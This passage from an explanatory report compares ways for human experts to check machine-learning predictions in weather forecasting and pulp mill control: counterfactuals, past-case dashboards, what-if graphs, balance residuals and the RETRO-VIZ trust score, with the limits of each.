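The developers also applied consistency checks to the training data, which were weather reports that the public submitted through an app. Some reports were implausible, such as ice pellets during summer storms, perhaps because people had mistaken hail for ice pellets. Becker and colleagues filtered the reports using the wet-bulb temperature, the temperature to which evaporation can cool the air. For example, they removed reports of freezing rain when the wet-bulb temperature at the surface was above 0 °C, and reports of rain when it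 was below −1 °C. This filtering and other selection reduced the number of samples from about 2.55 million to 1.5 million.

Without the filter, the network gave frozen precipitation a substantial probability even when the ground was well above freezing. Forecasters told the team that this would make them sceptical. The filter improved the network's physical consistency, but the team also tested the network on filtered reports, so the scores don't measure how it performs on any real events that break the filter's rules.

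Three National Weather Service forecasters advised the developers. The developers plan to collect systematic feedback from forecasters through the tool later, so nobody yet knows whether the tool helps forecasters recognise wrong predictions.

### Counterfactuals for pulp mill operators

A forecaster using the winter tool changes an input and sees how the prediction changes. A counterfactual explanation starts from the result the user wants and gives a change to the inputs that would produce it. The earlier kappa formula, 30 + 1.5x − 4z, predicts a kappa of 33 for a digester that has cooled by 2 °C with no extra chemical. To lower that to 32, the top of the acceptable band, an operator could warm the digester by about 0.7 °C or add a quarter of a unit of chemical.

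Such an answer can also describe an impossible state. The digester warms only if more heat enters it. If the model also uses steam flow as an input and the software changes only the temperature, the edited inputs describe a digester that warmed without extra heat.

Zhang and colleagues used real past cases instead of edited inputs. Their dashboard marks the desired kappa range in green, and the software searches the training data for the five most similar cases whose kappa stayed within that range. Suppose the forecast kappa is rising to 34. The operator clicks on the line for one of the five past cases, and the display updates the importance of each sensor to the model. The operator then plots the digester temperature for both periods and finds that it was 2 °C higher in the past case, which suggests that the present cook is too cold.

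A past case really happened, so its readings describe a possible state as long as the sensors were working. But it does not identify the smallest change that would bring kappa back, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The past cook may also have differed from the current one in ways no sensor recorded. If the mill was using another species of wood then, copying that cook's temperature could make today's pulp worse.

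The operators noticed this problem. Some were dissatisfied when the past readings did not closely match the current ones, and they wanted to know when each case had occurred, whether its values came from sensors or the laboratory, and what else was happening in the plant at the time. For understanding a prediction, four of the five preferred both past cases and sensor importance. For deciding what to adjust, three preferred the past cases alone and one preferred both.

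These preferences make the design worth developing, but they do not show that operators would reject more wrong forecasts. All five operators came from one plant, and the mislabelled sensors made some of the problem-solving questions hard to answer.

### Designing a what-if graph with operators

In *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) let pulp mill operators shape a tool from the start, an approach called participatory design. Twelve operators took part over three stages. The researchers first interviewed five of them about their work and a previous AI interface that had failed. Six then worked in pairs in workshops, changing or discarding paper sketches of possible features. Finally, three operators who had not seen the design tried a clickable mock-up for about 45 minutes each.

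The researchers originally wanted ways for operators to give feedback that would improve the model. The operators saw little point in rating predictions, because this would help the model without helping them run the process. In the first workshop, they came up with a graph that would do both. An operator drags a planned action or an outside influence into the kappa forecast, and the software recalculates the curve. The action might be a change in the H-factor, which combines cooking time and temperature, and the influence might be wetter wood chips. One operator who tried the mock-up said "today we guess a lot" and found the idea of testing actions interesting.

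This graph would let operators check the direction of an effect, such as whether adding alkali, a cooking chemical, lowers the predicted kappa. If the curve rises instead, an operator who uses the graph only for planning might take that as advice and reduce the dose. The graph shows how the model's prediction would change, which may differ from how the pulp would change.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European industrial AI research project EXPLAIN, recommends evaluating a model separately from the explanations of its predictions, because operators, unlike designers, often do not distinguish between the two. For example, a what-if graph could accurately show a bad model's responses or misrepresent those of a good one.

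Hashmati and colleagues also recommend letting operators mark a forecast as higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected, and add a reason. If operators did this before the laboratory result arrived, the mill could later check which of their doubts were justified. The researchers also recommend letting operators choose among several models, expecting the inaccurate ones to gradually fall out of use. This would work only if operators could see each model's past errors. Otherwise they might choose the model whose forecasts match their expectations.

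The operators helped the researchers avoid features nobody wanted, such as competitive scores. However, the researchers supplied the first sketches, which may have steered the discussion, and the final three participants worked through hypothetical scenarios. The study provides evidence that operators would like such a graph but doesn't show whether they would use it well.

### Balance residuals and learned constraints

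Software can do the comparison itself and alert the expert when something does not fit. For a tank, it can compute the balance residual

r = inflow − outflow − rate of change of storage

which should be close to zero. Suppose random errors in the three terms have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 litres a second. If they are independent, r has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.3. The table shows what happens at two alarm limits if the software checks once a minute and the errors follow a normal distribution.

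| Alarm when r is beyond | False alarms a day | Chance that one check detects a leak of 0.5 litres a second |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.6 | about 66 | 37% |
| ±0.9 | about 4 | 9% |

A stricter alarm limit catches more leaks but interrupts the operator much more often. A plant with 50 such tanks would have nearly 200 false alarms a day even at the wider limit. Averaging over ten minutes would reduce random error, but not the error of a badly calibrated meter. The same calculation works on predicted flows and levels, but the limit must be wider because predictions have larger errors.

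A developer who cannot write down the relevant laws can use software to look for constraints in the data. *Trust-Based Cloud Machine Learning Model Selection* (Qolomany, Mohammed and colleagues, 2020) summarises one such method, by Fariha and colleagues, called "data invariants". It looks for properties of the data that vary very little and measures how far a new case departs from them. If the departure is large, people should not trust a model's prediction for that case.

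In the kappa records from the earlier example, operators always added one unit of chemical when the digester cooled by 2 °C, so x − 2z, the cooling minus twice the extra dose, was zero in every record. If the digester cooled by 2 °C and nobody added chemical, the value would be 2 and the software would flag the case. The warning would be useful because the three formulas that fitted the old records equally well predict 33, 29 and 30 for this case.

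But the learned constraint describes the operators' habit, and no physical law requires them to keep it. If the mill happens to use the formula with the correct effects, its prediction of 33 is right and the flag is a false alarm. The flag shows only that the past data could not test the prediction.

### Support from similar cases

RETRO-VIZ, the method behind the retailer's display described earlier, scores how well similar training cases support a prediction. De Bie and colleagues first remove the 10% of training cases on which the model made its largest errors. The software then finds the remaining cases most similar to the new one and computes two numbers. The average distance to these neighbours is d₁, and d₂ is the difference between the prediction and the average true value of the neighbours. The score is

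R = −(β d₁ + (1 − β) d₂)

with β normally set to 0.5. Suppose a kappa forecast has d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.2 on standardised scales, so R is −0.3. If the scores of the training cases run from −1.5 to −0.1, the software converts this to (−0.3 + 1.5) / 1.4, or about 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast with d₁ = 1.6 and d₂ = 0.8 would score only 0.21.

The accompanying chart has one vertical axis for each input and one for the prediction. Each case appears as a line crossing all the axes. If the new case's line is far from its neighbours on the input axes, the training data contained nothing similar. If the lines stay close together on the input axes and separate only at the prediction axis, the prediction is unusual for familiar inputs.

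De Bie and colleagues tested the score on 13 datasets with nine models each. In all 117 combinations, predictions with lower scores tended to have larger errors, and the correlation averaged −0.56. But it varied widely. On the retailer's sales data, it was −0.65 for a random forest and only −0.06 for a linear model. The team deliberately chose conditions that make models fail, such as training on white wines and testing on red ones, so the results may not apply to the everyday errors of a well-built model.

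The method generally worked less well for models based on decision trees. A tree predicts only values within the range of its training data, so d₂ stays fairly small even when the prediction is bad.

### What the RETRO-VIZ user study measured

The user study had 41 participants, all data scientists or analysts at the company. They saw three pairs of charts without the scores and chose the more trustworthy prediction in each. Between 93% and 98% chose correctly. When asked why a single prediction was or was not trustworthy, between 68% and 83% gave the expected reason.

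However, the "correct" answer was the prediction with the higher RETRO score, whatever its actual error. The study therefore shows that people can read the charts as the designers intended, but not that they can identify wrong predictions. Some participants seem to have missed this distinction, since 63% agreed that the chart showed how accurate the prediction was. But only 34% agreed that it gave them all the information they needed.

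A model can be right about an unfamiliar case, so a low score does not prove an error. If a digester cools by 4 °C for the first time and each degree really does add 1.5 to kappa, a forecast of 36 is correct. The neighbouring cooks all had less cooling and lower kappa numbers, so both d₁ and d₂ are large. Distance can also mislead when the inputs include an irrelevant variable. For example, two cooks could be far apart only because the outdoor temperatures differed.

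A high score can be wrong too. If the mill switches to another species of wood and no input records it, today's readings may closely match those from many past cases with a quite different kappa. An expert who knows about the switch has better evidence than the score.

### Effort, false alarms and misplaced trust

The designs differ in how much work they leave to the expert and in how they can go wrong:

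| Design | Effort for the expert | Typical false alarm | How it can raise trust wrongly | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related variables on one screen | Low, but the expert must know the relation | A loose relation breaks for a good reason | Familiar readings look reassuring | Small studies with working forecasters and operators |
| Ecological display | Low in use, after training | A faulty sensor breaks a drawn balance | Derived values make a balance close | Experiments mainly with non-professionals |
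| What-if graph or profile | High, since each test takes thought | An edit creates an impossible state | A sensible response says little about today's inputs | A mock-up with three operators; no systematic test of the winter tool |
| Dashboard of past cases | Moderate | A good forecast lacks a similar past case | A similar case hides an unrecorded difference | Five operators at one plant |
| Computed check | Very low until it raises a flag | A correct prediction in new conditions | No flag looks like approval | RETRO-VIZ with 41 data scientists and analysts |

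What-if tools take the most effort, so they suit an engineer inspecting a new model, or a forecaster with time before a storm, better than an operator dealing with a fault. Using them may also make people feel that they understand the model. If the model responds sensibly to ten changes, a forecaster may become more confident in today's forecast, even though those responses are no evidence that its inputs are right.

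Computed checks take the least effort, and experts can combine them with the other designs. De Bie and colleagues suggest showing their chart only when a prediction's score falls below a threshold. This would save time but give experts little reason to examine the other predictions, and those who didn't would accept every bad one that the check missed. Students who had never experienced a missed alarm similarly overlooked faults in the simulated spacecraft plant. A mill that installs such a check could therefore have its operators examine a few unflagged forecasts each week and compare them with the laboratory results.
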